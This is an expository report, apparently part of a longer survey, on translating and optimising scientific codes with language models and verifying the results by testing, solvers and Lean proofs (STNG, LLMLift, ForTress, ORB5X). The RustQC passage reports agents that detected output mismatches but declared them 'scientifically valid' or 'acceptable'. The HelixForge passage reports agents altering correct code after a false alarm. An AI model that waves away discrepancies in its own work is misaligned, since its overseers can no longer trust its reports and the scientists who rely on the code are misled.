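Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries, including SciPy, which many scientists use. They kept only faults that the libraries' own tests missed, then had a language model write new tests from the faulty code. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of these tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and existing test generators would have discarded those, because they keep only tests that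 pass on the code they are given.

The percentages apply to code that is already wrong, so the rate across all code would be lower. A translation project can avoid the problem by taking its expected test values from the reference code.

Even a good reference output does not help if the agent may decide which differences matter. Philip Ewels had agents combine fifteen quality-control tools for RNA data into one program, RustQC, which cut the running time on a large dataset from more than 15 hours to 15 minutes. The first version took days, but matching the old outputs took another month. The agent had nearly always detected the remaining differences, but declared them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable". Ewels compared every output with the original tools' output instead of reading the code line by line, and he never let the model judge whether its own results were correct.

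A faulty test can also lead agents to damage correct code. In HelixForge, a program that inserts known mutations into real sequencing data, a check raised a false alarm because of the way it sampled the data, and the agents changed the program in response.

People were least involved in the work on HI.SIM, a C program that simulates DNA sequencing reads. Andrew Ho of OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to make it faster and hardly intervened after the first prompt. The model found the improvements, built the benchmarks and checked that the output stayed byte-identical. After a second pass with GPT-5.6, the total running time on four workloads had fallen by 31%.

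The task suited this approach because the changes were small edits within one language and, as in GAMESS, outputs were compared exactly, so no one had to judge whether a difference was acceptable. But the model also chose the test workloads, and all four used the same artificial error profile, with reads averaging 15,000 bases and 1% errors. The byte-identical output is therefore evidence only for that profile.

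## Proving a translated loop equivalent to the original

Several errors in the reservoir, genomics and Rust projects got past the tests because the tests used too few inputs or the wrong ones. An equivalence proof avoids this problem because it covers every input.

*Verified Lifting of Stencil Computations* (Kamil, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to Fortran stencil loops, which update each grid point from its neighbours. Its tool, STNG, translates these loops into Halide, a language for image and grid computations that runs on CPUs and GPUs. STNG finds a short formula for what the loop computes, proves that the formula is correct, and then generates the Halide code from it. The method is called verified lifting because it lifts the code to a more abstract description.

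### A small loop and its summary

This is the paper's own example with simpler names:

```
do j = 1, m
  left = b(1, j)
  do i = 2, n
    here = b(i, j)
    a(i, j) = here + left
    left = here
  end do
end do
```

The loop adds each value to the one before it in the same column. It keeps the previous value in `left` to save a memory access, which hides the simple formula behind the loop. The summary states the formula openly:

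a(i, j) = b(i − 1, j) + b(i, j), for every i from 2 to n and every j from 1 to m.

Running the loop can confirm this for particular values of n and m. Proving it for all of them takes a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass and stays true after every pass. For the outer loop, the invariant is that when pass j begins, columns 1 to j − 1 of `a` already match the formula. Three conditions then have to hold:

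1. The invariant is true at the start. When j is 1 there are no earlier columns, so nothing can be wrong.
2. Each pass preserves it. If the columns before j are right and the loop runs pass j, the columns before j + 1 are right.
3. It implies the summary at the end. The loop stops when j reaches m + 1, and the invariant then covers columns 1 to m.

The second condition depends on the inner loop, which needs its own invariant: the entries of column j above row i are correct, and `left` equals b(i − 1, j). The loop body then stores b(i, j) + b(i − 1, j) and sets `left` to b(i, j), as the next pass requires.

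STNG passes these conditions to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a logical formula false. If Z3 proves that no such values exist, the summary holds for grids of every size. If the summary had b(i + 1, j), the neighbour on the wrong side, in place of b(i − 1, j), no invariant could satisfy all three conditions.

A proof can fail even when the summary is correct. For example, "j is at most m + 1" is a true invariant of this loop and meets the first two conditions, but it is too weak to prove the third. The summary must also cover every cell the loop writes, or a formula for half the grid could pass.

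### What STNG could lift

Checking the conditions is mechanical, but a person or a tool must first find the summary and the invariants. STNG runs the loop on a small grid with symbols in place of the input numbers. In the example, a(6, 3) becomes b(5, 3) + b(6, 3) and a(4, 2) becomes b(3, 2) + b(4, 2). The tool infers that every output is a sum of two entries of `b`, and a search program finds which two. It tests candidates on small cases and sends those that pass to Z3.

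Kamil and colleagues tried STNG on benchmarks, a fluid-flow program, a kernel from a model of the Earth's mantle and five deliberately difficult stencils. The tool picked out 93 candidate loops and lifted 77. Of the other 16, five were not stencils, two took too long, and nine failed for reasons the researchers consider engineering problems, such as loops that count downwards. Six of the 77 also needed a programmer to add an assumption, for example that an array is at least as large as the loop's range, and the proofs for those six hold only if the assumptions are true.

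The success rate is weak evidence about whole programs, because STNG had already excluded loops with conditional statements or calls to most other procedures. Many of the 77 loops were also simple, though at least 23 contained manual optimisations that required nontrivial reasoning. Search times ranged from a second to almost 18 hours.

### Letting a language model propose the proof

A language model can replace the slow search, and its mistakes are harmless as long as the solver rejects them. *Verified Code Transpilation with LLMs* (Bhatia, Qiu et al., 2024) describes LLMLift, a tool that works this way. Its prompt gives GPT-4 the original function and short Python definitions of the operations available in the target language. GPT-4 writes a summary of the function using those operations, and a second prompt asks it for the loop invariants. A parser rejects anything the solver cannot read,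 and the solver checks the rest. If none of the invariants works, LLMLift treats the summary as wrong and tells GPT-4 not to propose it again.

One rejected answer was for a function that blends two images. The correct formula adds two pixel values and subtracts their product divided by 255. GPT-4 instead divided the product by 32 times itself, so the pixel values cancelled out of that term. A test on real images would also have caught such a large error, but the solver catches subtle errors with the same procedure it used here.

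| Translation | LLMLift | Earlier tool |
|---|---|---|
| Java to Spark, for large datasets | 44 of 45 | 40 of 45 |
| C to instructions for network switches | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| C++ to TACO, a language for tables of numbers | 60 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| C++ to a set of common tensor operations | 23 of 23 | 23 of 23 |

These functions are short, and none is in Fortran. They have no side effects and only compute a result from their inputs, and the network programs contain no loops. The examples in the prompts work on integers, which avoids rounding. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4 do the easy part of a port, but they showed that an unreliable model and a strict checker can together produce reliable translations.

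### Results from 2025 and 2026

Current models can write much longer proofs. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested whether five of them could prove two programs equivalent without going through a summary. The model divides both programs into matching fragments and states how their variables relate before and after each one. A checker then tests each statement and whether the statements fit together. It accepted 56.4% of first attempts. When the models could revise their proofs using the checker's feedback, the share rose to 80%, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 each exceeded 97%.

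One pair of programs shows why the checker is needed. Both draw a row of the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, by repeatedly updating two numbers, x and y, for each pixel. The original resets x and y to zero at the end of each pixel, while a faster version resets them at the start of the next. When asked for an explanation in ordinary words, Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent but wrongly said that x and y agree whenever the outer loop begins a new pass. In one run, at the start of the second pass, the original has (0, 0) and the faster version has (5, 0). The correct invariant has separate cases for before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last pixel. Opus found this invariant when it used the checkable format, although it had first left the whole relation between the two outer loops as an assumption.

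All 200 program pairs in the study are equivalent, so the study does not show how the models behave when a translation is wrong. The programs are also small, and the two languages were designed for the experiment.

*Stencil-Lifting* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer tool for Fortran stencils that derives the summary and its invariants directly from the data flow through the nested loops, without a search. On the loops that STNG could lift, the tool was on average 31.62 times faster, and one loop that had taken STNG more than four hours took 9.4 seconds. It also handles conditional statements, which matter because stencil codes often treat the edge of the grid differently from the interior. The evaluation includes eighteen kernels from WRF, a widely used weather model. However, the tool deletes instructions for running a loop in parallel before it analyses the loop, so the result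 assumes that the threads do not interfere with one another.

### All inputs up to a given size

The proofs for STNG's summaries are unbounded, meaning they hold for any grid size. A bounded check covers every possible array value, but only for arrays up to a fixed size. It needs no loop invariant, since a loop over at most four elements, for example, can be written out as four steps.

In *Guided Tensor Lifting*, Li, de Souza Magalhães and colleagues (2025) translate C into TACO. They ask GPT-4 for ten translations, build a search space around its answers and test candidates on examples. A model checker then compares the best candidate with the original for all inputs up to a fixed bound. The method solved 76 of 77 problems, while GPT-4 alone solved 34.

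Many indexing mistakes show up on tiny arrays, so a bounded check is much stronger than a handful of tests. It can still miss an error that appears only on problems larger than the bound, such as a temporary array with room for only 100 values. In Hassnain's hexagonal-number example, the bound was too small to expose the wrong formula.

### Proofs about numbers that computers do not use

Most of these proofs treat the numbers in a program as exact. Kamil and colleagues use real numbers in the final proof, and the C-to-TACO checker uses fractions. The faster Mandelbrot program is equivalent to the original only in exact arithmetic, because it replaces 2xy with (x + y)² − x² − y². In double precision, with x = 1 and y = 10⁻¹⁷, the first expression gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ but the second gives −10⁻³⁴, because x + y rounds to 1.

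A proof over the real numbers therefore rules out a skipped row, a wrong neighbour or a mistyped constant, but it does not bound rounding differences. It would not have predicted the CReSS grid point where the CPU and GPU results fell on opposite sides of a temperature threshold. Kamil and colleagues considered a stricter proof futile, since Halide reorders arithmetic and guarantees correct results only for real numbers. That argument is fair for a port that has to reorder sums to run fast, but the port's owner still needs another way to measure how far the rounded results drift.

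Proofs about floating-point numbers are possible for small kernels. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) asked language models to write GPU versions of 30 standard neural-network operations and prove them equivalent to the originals in single precision. The proofs are written in Lean, so a computer checks every step. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all 30 within five attempts each, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 18.

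One of the rejected kernels replaces negative numbers with zero. It tested whether a value was less than zero, which would be correct for real numbers, but floating-point arithmetic has both a positive and a negative zero. Negative zero is not less than zero, so the kernel returned it unchanged where the original returns positive zero. The two zeros compare as equal, but dividing 1 by positive zero gives plus infinity and dividing 1 by negative zero gives minus infinity. A more worrying kernel dropped "not a number" values that the original passes on, which could hide evidence of an earlier failure. GPT-5.6 Terra never corrected this second kernel.

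The checker also rejected a kernel that agreed with the original on every input, because its automatic methods could not prove that the two ways of writing the formula were equivalent. As with the weak invariant, a rejection may only mean that the proof is too hard for the checker.

The proofs by Browne and colleagues still leave out one source of rounding differences. They treat functions such as `exp()` as unknown and assume that both programs use the same implementation. This holds when both run on the same device with the same library, but it can fail between a CPU and a GPU, which is the usual case when a team ports a simulation code. The proofs also compare the order in which a kernel adds numbers, so a GPU kernel that regroups a sum to run faster would not count as equivalent.

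The proofs also apply to a sequential version of each kernel. A different tool checks that the GPU's threads do not interfere with each other or read outside their memory, and only 23 of the 30 kernels passed it for each model. Opus 5 passed both checks on 22 kernels and GPT-5.6 Terra on 11.

### Where whole programs stop the proof

Proving every loop in a port equivalent to the original would leave the connections between loops unchecked. The stale halo and the lost fresh water in the FESOM2 ports were both errors in these connections. Proofs that rule out such errors would have to cover shared data and communication between processes, and the number of possible states grows very quickly.

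Lee, Dubey and Hückelheim (2026), in *Developing a Numerical Algorithm with CIVL Model Checking in the Loop*, used bounded model checking while writing a new algorithm for Flash-X, a large Fortran simulation framework. Because the algorithm was new, they had no reference code to compare it with. It spreads a particle's mass over nearby grid cells. They used the model checker CIVL to prove that the total mass stays the same and that its centre lies at the particle's position (except near edges where the algorithm deliberately moves mass). The proof covers every position of one particle, but only on a few fixed grids and with at most three processes.

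Flash-X's grid code alone has about 150,000 lines, too many for CIVL to handle. The team replaced it with a 400-line imitation in C, and nothing automatically checks that the imitation behaves like the original. The new algorithm was also written in C, so its eventual Fortran version will need its own check. Verification took 10 to 23 seconds for one-dimensional cases and 18 to 50 minutes for two-dimensional ones. The team left three-dimensional cases for later.

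Even so, CIVL found a serious bug. A process that owned no particles reserved space for only one incoming particle from its neighbours, although it could receive more. The extra data would overwrite other memory, probably without causing a crash. The ordinary tests missed this because they scattered about a hundred particles at random, so every process owned at least one. Lee and colleagues fixed the bug by basing the size of that space on the total number of particles.

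### One translation or the whole translator

Verified lifting produces a new proof for each loop, so it can fail on any new loop. The translator can be a search program or a language model, and nobody has to trust it because the solver checks its output.

The alternative is to prove once that a translator always preserves a program's meaning. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler with such a proof, and *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents ported it to Lean in six weeks. Nobody can prove that a language model always preserves meaning, because it follows no fixed set of rules, but language models can help write the proof for a translator that does follow fixed rules.

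In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Code prove one step of another verified compiler, CertiCoq, correct. It wrote about 7,800 lines of proof in about 96 hours. She guided it but wrote none of the proof herself. Human experts had taken several months to prove a closely related step, but Claude Code used their 5,300-line proof as a template, so the comparison somewhat favors the agent.

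A proof of this kind covers every program that the translator accepts, but its scope is also limited. *FloatLib* (2026), a Lean library for floating-point arithmetic, proves its operations correct as Lean functions, but its proofs do not cover the processor's instructions. *ForTress* aims to bring assurance and determinism to the translation of Fortran into Python with language models.

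## ForTress: proving the rules of a Fortran-to-Python translator

Fortran's ANINT function and the `round` function of NumPy, Python's array library, both round to the nearest whole number, and they differ only when a number lies exactly halfway between two whole numbers. ANINT then rounds away from zero, according to the *ANInt Intrinsic* page of the GNU compiler (GCC) manual, while NumPy rounds to the even number. Both functions turn 1.5 into 2, but ANINT turns 2.5 into 3 and NumPy turns it into 2.

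*ForTress* uses this mismatch as its motivating example. In a translation of Quantum ESPRESSO, a large program for calculating the electronic structure of materials, replacing ANINT with NumPy's `round` changed components of a dipole from −4 to 4. A dipole measures how far positive and negative charge are separated.

A difference in rounding rules can flip a sign in a common formula. A crystal repeats in every direction, so programs often fold a distance d back into one cell of length L by computing d − L × ANINT(d/L). Suppose the cell is 8 units long and the distance is 4. Then d/L is 0.5, which ANINT rounds to 1 and NumPy rounds to 0, so Fortran gives −4 and Python gives 4. (Quantum ESPRESSO's code may use a different formula.) Tests on random inputs would hardly ever expose the error, because a random sixteen-digit number is almost never an exact half, but atoms in crystals often sit exactly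 halfway along the cell.

Newer models don't reliably avoid such mistakes. The ForTress team had an older and a newer language model translate 50 code snippets. On average, the older model mistranslated 46.5 of them and the newer one 34.5. The newer model also introduced a new error by writing `floor(x + 0.5)`, which adds a half and rounds down. This is right for 2.5 but turns −2.5 into −2, where Fortran gives −3. The *ANINT* page of GCC's manual gives one formula for positive numbers and another for the rest, and the model's version matches only the positive case.

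The same problem exists in other languages. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026) lists Python's built-in `round`, which also rounds halves to the even number, among the differences that cause a translated program to return a wrong result without any error message.

### Rules in place of repeated translation

A person who spots the ANINT mistake can correct the language model, but it may repeat the mistake in the next file. ForTress therefore has the model write translation rules that an ordinary program applies, so the same Fortran always becomes the same Python. This addresses the objection of the Fortran programmers who disliked adding randomness to a conversion.

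A rule has three parts. The pattern describes the Fortran construct that the rule translates, the guard is a condition that must hold before the rule applies, and the output is the Python code that replaces the construct. Here are four rules at work on a loop from Duo, a program that calculates the spectra of two-atom molecules:

| Fortran | Condition | Python | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(r-r0)**2` | The exponent is a non-zero integer constant | `(r-r0)*(r-r0)` | The GNU compiler, gfortran, turns a square into a multiplication |
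| `z**k` | The exponent is an integer variable | `_f_powi(z,k)` | This helper function multiplies in gfortran's order |
| `parameters(k+3)` | The array counts from 1 | `parameters[(k+3)-1]` | Python counts from 0 |
| `do k=0,N-3` | The loop advances by 1 | `for k in range(0,n-3+1)` | Fortran includes the upper limit |

The order of multiplication matters because every product is rounded. For example, if products are rounded to three significant digits, multiplying 1.23 by itself repeatedly gives 1.51, then 1.86, then 2.29 for the fourth power, while squaring 1.51 gives 2.28. A translator that aims for bit-identical results has to know which order the Fortran compiler used.

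The translation rules follow the nested structure of the code. For `z**k` times an array element, the translator translates each factor separately and combines the results with its rule for multiplication.

New rules come from debugging. The language model proposes a rule, ForTress translates a routine with it, and a test component runs the Fortran and Python routines on separate copies of the same inputs. The test component can also run the original program with a few translated routines swapped in, which exposes errors in shared data. It records the arguments at the start and end of each routine and the values that decide each branch, so it can find the first mismatch even if a later step hides it. If a routine never runs, ForTress reports it as uncovered rather than passed. The model then uses the mismatches to revise the rule.

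### The statement behind a proof

Differential testing of this kind checks only the inputs someone tried. For a wider guarantee, ForTress uses Lean, the proof checker also used for the GPU kernels in the previous section. A language model writes Lean definitions of what a piece of Fortran and a piece of Python mean, then states that the translation rule preserves meaning and tries to prove it.

In words, the statement is as follows. Take any Fortran expression that the rule accepts, and start the two programs with matching data. If the Fortran expression produces a value, the Python output must produce a matching value. In symbols, for all s, c, σ_F, σ_P and v_F:

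g(s, c) ∧ A ∧ σ_F ~ σ_P ∧ ⟦s⟧(σ_F) = v_F ⟹ there is a v_P with ⟦e(s, c)⟧(σ_P) = v_P and v_F ~ v_P

- s is the Fortran expression and c its context, such as the declared types of the variables
- g is the guard and A stands for any further assumptions
- σ_F and σ_P are the data that the Fortran and Python programs hold in memory
- e(s, c) is the Python that the rule writes
- ⟦ ⟧ means "the value of", and ~ means "matches"

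Matching allows for differences in convention. The Fortran element a(5) matches the Python element a[4] if the Fortran array's indices start at 1, and a Fortran 0.0 matches a Python integer 0.

The guarantee runs only from the Fortran to the Python, so it places no requirement on the Python when the Fortran has no defined result, for example because it divides by zero.

For the rule that turns ANINT into NumPy's `round`, the statement is that the two functions agree for every x. A single counterexample, such as x = 2.5, refutes it. Lean checks such a refutation as strictly as it checks a proof.

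A proof about a single rule doesn't show that the rule is safe to combine with others, so ForTress also proves theorems about combinations. One theorem covers any expression built from 34 of the rules, and another covers seven kinds of statements, including assignments, conditionals and some loops. Using these theorems, ForTress proves the translation of a whole loop, y(i) = a × x(i) + y(i), correct for every array length n. The translated loop needs an extra step at the end, because Fortran leaves the loop counter at n + 1 and Python leaves it at n.

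Verified lifting needs a separate summary and invariants for each new loop, while ForTress's general theorem is proved once for all the loops it covers. The published theorem for expressions assumes the rules for Intel's Fortran compiler, but the team ran its tests against gfortran. This mismatch probably matters little in exact arithmetic, where the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result.

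### How a counterexample repairs a rule

Another rule concerned powers of integers. One of the Fortran programs computes `radix ** level` with two integers and converts the result to a real number. If radix is 2 and level is −1, Fortran's integer arithmetic gives 0, which converts to 0.0. The rule had translated this code as `float(radix ** level)`, which gives 0.5 in Python.

The language model built a refutation from the values 2 and −1, and Lean accepted it. The model then wrote a new rule that checks that both operands are integers before calling a helper function that imitates Fortran's integer powers. Finally, it proved the new rule correct for every integer exponent. Of the project's 121 proofs, 31 followed such a counterexample, including the one for the ANINT rule.

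The team compared ForTress with a direct translation by Claude Opus 5.5, which mistakenly kept `float(radix ** level)`. Test feedback can correct such an error only if a test uses a negative exponent.

*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) applies the same division of labour to compiler optimisations. Models write the proofs or counterexamples, and Lean checks them.

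### What people must still check

Lean checks whether a theorem follows from its definitions, but it cannot check whether the definitions match how Fortran and Python behave. The language model writes the rules, the definitions and the statements to prove. If it misunderstood ANINT in the same way in all three, Lean would accept the proof even though the translation was wrong.

The ANINT example shows how easily this could happen. *PastaLean* (2026), a paper on translating Python into Lean, points out that the `round` function in Lean's main mathematics library rounds halves up. It turns 2.5 into 3 and −2.5 into −2. If someone had defined ANINT with this function because the name looked right, Lean would have accepted a proof that ANINT equals the newer model's wrong translation, `floor(x + 0.5)`, which also rounds halves up.

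Before the team relies on a proof, human experts therefore compare the definitions with the Fortran 2018 standard, the Python and NumPy documentation, and the behaviour of compilers on small test programs. They also check that the rule in the Lean statement matches the rule in the translator, because the translator is written in Python and Lean does not check it.

This review covered 188 audit records, the team's files on individual rules or parts of rules, and took about one person-week. That is about 13 minutes per record, assuming a 40-hour week. Lean and its supporting scripts recheck the whole proof library in under two minutes, so the human review is the slow step. It is also the step where a mistake could go unnoticed.

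*IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) describes a tool that translates COBOL into Python by fixed rules and uses the solver Z3 to prove the two versions equivalent. In one check, Blain ran 49 proved programs written by other people, and in 24 of them the result disagreed with the real COBOL system on a variable that the proof covered. The proofs were valid for the tool's definitions, but those definitions left out part of COBOL. They use exact numbers, while COBOL stores numbers in fields of fixed size and may cut off or round digits. ForTress is better protected against this problem because its team also runs the translated programs and compares their results with those of the original.

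### Seventeen benchmarks

The team tested ForTress on 17 benchmarks from 15 scientific programs. The programs include models of clouds, ocean waves and ice sheets, and NJOY2016, which processes nuclear data. ForTress translated 1,015 of the 1,021 routines that the benchmarks ran, and the Fortran in its scope totaled 105,631 lines. The results were bitwise identical to the Fortran in all tests, though a few tests needed a special setup.

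Some of the programs are far larger than the part that the benchmarks ran:

| Program | Field | Lines in the program | Lines in routines that ran | Direct translation by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum ESPRESSO | Electronic structure | 570,099 | 8,242 | Identical |
| WAVEWATCH III | Ocean waves | 183,354 | 7,036 | Two failing calls |
| RRTMG | Radiation in the atmosphere | 173,296 | 13,320 | No reliable comparison |
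| CLUBB | Clouds and turbulence | 144,864 | 22,606 | Identical |
| NJOY2016 | Nuclear data | 100,487 | 4,190 | Identical |
| CARMA | Aerosols | 21,705 | 9,919 | No reliable comparison |
| COSP2 | Satellite observations | 18,411 | 9,583 | Five failing calls |

The 15 programs total about 1.8 million lines, so the translated routines make up roughly 6% of the code. Even within those routines, some lines may be in branches that no benchmark executed.

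The Python code called the six untranslated Fortran routines through wrappers. Four, all in CARMA, create complicated nested data structures that ForTress cannot yet pass between the languages. One in COSP2 reads from a file that is already open, and one in the ice-sheet model uses data that Fortran keeps private.

The comparison covered about 324 million individual numbers, but that total overstates how thorough it was. Every element of an output array counts as one number, and a single satellite-observation test contributed 141 million of them. The benchmark for FATES, a vegetation model, contributed only 1,299. Finding errors depends on how varied the inputs are, and the total is a poor measure of that.

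### Errors in the direct translation and in the Fortran

For the direct translation, the team removed the rules, the proofs and the human review but kept the feedback from test runs. Opus 5.5 could repair its code any number of times. Its translations matched the Fortran bit for bit on 13 of the 17 benchmarks, including Quantum ESPRESSO, so on most programs the tests alone don't distinguish the two approaches.

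Seven calls to routines failed, five in COSP2 and two in WAVEWATCH III. Six of these involved the mathematical functions in libmvec, a GNU library that processes several numbers at once and may round results differently from the ordinary functions. In one of the six, a fourth power was off by 18 times the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. Most scientists would accept such a difference, and it would fall within a sensible tolerance. The team did not find the cause of the seventh failure, so it could be a real translation error.

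In the other two benchmarks, CARMA and RRTMG, the original Fortran reads uninitialised memory, so its results depend on whatever that memory happens to contain. Opus 5.5 did not recognise this defect and could not tell a bug in the Fortran from a bug in its translation. No translator could reliably match such a program, because the original may give different results from run to run.

The ForTress team found the faulty reads and had both versions fill newly allocated memory with zeros. Without this step, the two versions matched in 25 of CARMA's 27 tests and 29 of RRTMG's 30. The other three matched only with it, so the claim of identical results in all tests depends on this step. Filling memory with zeros is a fair way to compare the two versions, but the Fortran still has the bug, and a user who runs it normally may get a different answer.

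### Which rules have proofs

ForTress accumulated 193 rules over the 15 programs. Most translate parts of the language or its arithmetic, and 17 handle the software environment. The 188 audit records cover all 193 rules:

| Status | Records |
|---|---|
| Proved under the basic assumptions | 80 |
| Proved under an additional condition | 41 |
| A test run found a counterexample, without a refutation in Lean | 5 |
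| The Lean definitions lack something the proof needs | 11 |
| Correctness depends on settings or extensions that the user supplies | 9 |
| Unfinished | 42 |

About a third of the records (67) therefore have no proof. Most of the unfinished ones are clear claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

Each of the 41 conditional proofs depends on a condition that the rule itself does not guarantee. One proof concerns array sections. In Fortran, a(1:-1) is empty because the upper limit is below the lower one. Shifting the lower limit to Python's counting gives a[0:-1], which selects everything except the last element. For an array of five numbers, Fortran selects none and Python selects four. A program could reach this case through a section like a(1:n-1) when n is 0. The proof assumes that all sections lie within the array, so the translator has to check this or the user has to guarantee it.

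In Fortran, a local variable given a starting value in its declaration keeps its latest value between calls to the routine. One of the five counterexamples from test runs involved a candidate translation that reset such a variable on every call, so a counter would never get past its first step.

One of the 11 records outside the Lean definitions is Fortran's TRANSFER function, which reinterprets the bits of one kind of number as another kind. The definitions cannot describe TRANSFER because they treat numbers as mathematical values without bits. The packed-label error in GAMESS, where an array of the wrong type held integer codes, also depended on the bits of a number.

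Floating-point rounding is missing from all the proofs, because the Lean definitions use exact integers and real numbers. The manual's formula for ANINT shows what this can hide. For positive x, it adds 0.5 and drops the fraction. That is correct for exact numbers, and a rule that copied the formula into Python could have a valid proof. But for 0.49999999999999994, the largest double-precision number below one half, adding 0.5 gives exactly 1 after rounding, so the formula returns 1 and the nearest whole number is 0. (This is an illustration, not an error that the team reports.)

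Proofs and bitwise tests partly cover each other's gaps. The proofs find wrong behaviour at unusual inputs, such as negative exponents and exact halves. The tests find rounding differences, but only for the inputs tested. Both could miss an unusual input that also causes a rounding problem.

### Reuse and cost

Rules are worth the effort only if they work for more than one program. To test this, the team measured the share of each program's required rule types that also occur in the other 14 programs. The share was 89% for COSP2 and above 90% for the other 14, including six at 100%. Rules from CLUBB alone covered at least 52% of what each of the other programs needed.

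This suggests that scientific Fortran programs share most of their constructs, which is plausible because the most common rules handle variable names, array positions and simple arithmetic. But the team developed ForTress on all 15 programs, so none of them was new to it. The rates also count only rule types, and if a program needs even one rule that is missing, a person or a model still has to supply it.

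Reuse also makes an error in any rule more serious. A wrong rule for ANINT would put the same error into every program that uses the function, and correcting the rule would fix all of those programs.

Model fees for the 15 programs were $960 with ForTress and $1,721 with direct translation, a saving of 44.2%. The team estimates that ForTress would have cost $760 without the Lean work, so the proofs added about $200. ForTress made more requests to the model than direct translation did, but each request produced less text because the model wrote rules instead of whole programs. In total, the model wrote 11.36 million tokens (word fragments) with ForTress and 25.88 million with direct translation.

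These sums leave out the person-week of review and other development costs, and the team says the sums cannot show how much a complete migration would save. The model fees are small either way, at about one cent per translated line. A week of an expert's time costs more than the $761 that ForTress saved, so the better argument for rules is that people can check them once and reuse them.

### Identical bits in two languages

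The FESOM2 team called byte-level equality across languages "neither attainable nor meaningful", and other researchers agree that it is unattainable. *Performance Portability Explained* (2026), on speeding up the cloud physics of ICON, describes testing for identical bits as "an unattainable undertaking", especially on GPUs. In that code, the Nvidia and GNU compilers evaluated the sum a + b + c in different orders and produced different results, even with optimisation switched off. As in CReSS, the mathematical functions also differed between CPUs and GPUs.

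The ICON researchers used a tolerance instead. They judged each output field against the largest difference between the original program's double-precision and single-precision results.

ForTress produced bit-identical results because its task was easier than that of these projects. Both versions ran on the same type of CPU, and the Fortran was compiled only with gfortran, so the team could find out what that compiler does and make the Python do the same.

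The basic operations are the easiest part because, as *Randompack* (2026) notes, the floating-point standard's rounding rules apply in Fortran and Python as well as in C++. The Python only has to perform these operations in the same order as the Fortran.

Python evaluates a + b + c from left to right, so a translator can match gfortran's order by adding parentheses wherever gfortran groups the terms differently. When gfortran replaces a square with a multiplication, the rules for powers make the translated Python multiply too, because Python's power operator may round differently.

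Functions such as exponentials are harder because the standard does not specify their last digit. Both versions must use the same library routine or an exact imitation of it. Most of the direct translation's failures arose in these functions.

*Randompack*, a library for generating random numbers, produces bit-identical results across several compilers and operating systems in much the same way. Its developers switch off compiler options that change floating-point results, such as the one that allows fused multiply-add. For most of its remaining functions, they replace a fast mathematical library with a slower one that gives the same results everywhere. Shen and colleagues took similar precautions for GAMESS.

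The FESOM2 team was therefore too pessimistic about moving between languages on a CPU, at least for the kind of routines ForTress translated. This conclusion doesn't extend to GPUs, where the order of addition varies.

The bit-for-bit match also covers only one build of the Fortran, with a particular compiler, set of options and library on a particular processor. The team says that any change to this setup requires new tests. To match exactly, the Python must also keep the original order of operations. Plain Python loops usually run far more slowly than compiled Fortran, and many ways to speed them up change that order.

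The test runs were also short compared with real use, and the team warns that its results may not extend to longer simulations. CLUBB's developers, who are reviewing the ForTress translation and have already adopted part of it, had run into this limit with Python code before the paper appeared. Their build log at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee (UWM, 2026) does not connect that code with ForTress. In July 2026 the developers changed one default setting, and a test that compares Python with Fortran began to fail on a simulation of clouds over the sea. The differences were small and appeared late in the run, so the developers limited the number of time steps in the test. That is reasonable if the cause was rounding, but a shorter test would also miss a slow error like the freshwater leak in FESOM2.

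## Reactor modelling: a fusion code and the rules for fission safety codes

NJOY2016, one of the programs that ForTress translated, prepares nuclear data for reactor physics simulations. Published AI translations of the simulation codes themselves are much rarer. The clearest case is a fusion code, which no regulator has to approve.

ORB5 simulates turbulence in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber where magnetic fields confine a plasma hot enough for fusion. Turbulence carries heat out of the plasma, which limits how well a fusion reactor works. Researchers in Switzerland and Germany used coding agents to translate ORB5 from Fortran into C++ with Kokkos. *ORB5X* gives portability as the main reason for the translation, because the Fortran version relies on Nvidia's compiler and is hard to install on new machines. The Fortran version has been tuned for a decade and is still faster than the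 port on machines where it runs.

### A plasma made of samples

A plasma has far too many particles for a computer to follow each one. ORB5 follows hundreds of millions of "markers", each of which stands for many real ions or electrons. A charged particle spirals tightly around the magnetic field, and ORB5 tracks only the centre of that spiral. In each time step it goes through the following cycle four times, to make the step more accurate:

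1. Each marker adds its share of charge and current to nearby points of a grid.
2. The program solves for the electric and magnetic fields on the grid.
3. It calculates the fields at the position of each marker.
4. It moves the markers accordingly.

Sampling makes the result noisy. The team compared the port with the Fortran on three benchmarks, the largest of which has 256 million markers and 33.6 million grid points, or about 7.6 markers per point. If the program placed the markers at random, the number near a given point would vary by about 1/√7.6, or 36%, from one sample to the next. ORB5 reduces the noise by using markers only for the plasma's deviation from a known background and by filtering the fields. Two correct programs with separate random samples would still differ by far more than rounding error, so a tester could compare only their averages, as climate modellers do.

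ORB5 avoids most of this problem because it places its starting markers with formulas that spread points evenly and produce the same points every time, instead of drawing them at random. The simplest such formula reverses the binary digits of a marker's number and puts them after the point. Number 1 becomes 0.1 in binary, which is 1/2. Number 2, which is 10 in binary, becomes 0.01, or 1/4. Number 3, which is 11, becomes 0.11, or 3/4.

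If a translation starts counting at 0, the first marker lands at 0 and the second at 1/2, so each later marker gets the position the previous marker had in the original. The new sample represents the plasma about as well as the old one, but the two programs no longer match marker by marker. The ORB5X team required the port to reproduce the loading details exactly because they affect reproducibility, noise and the early growth of waves.

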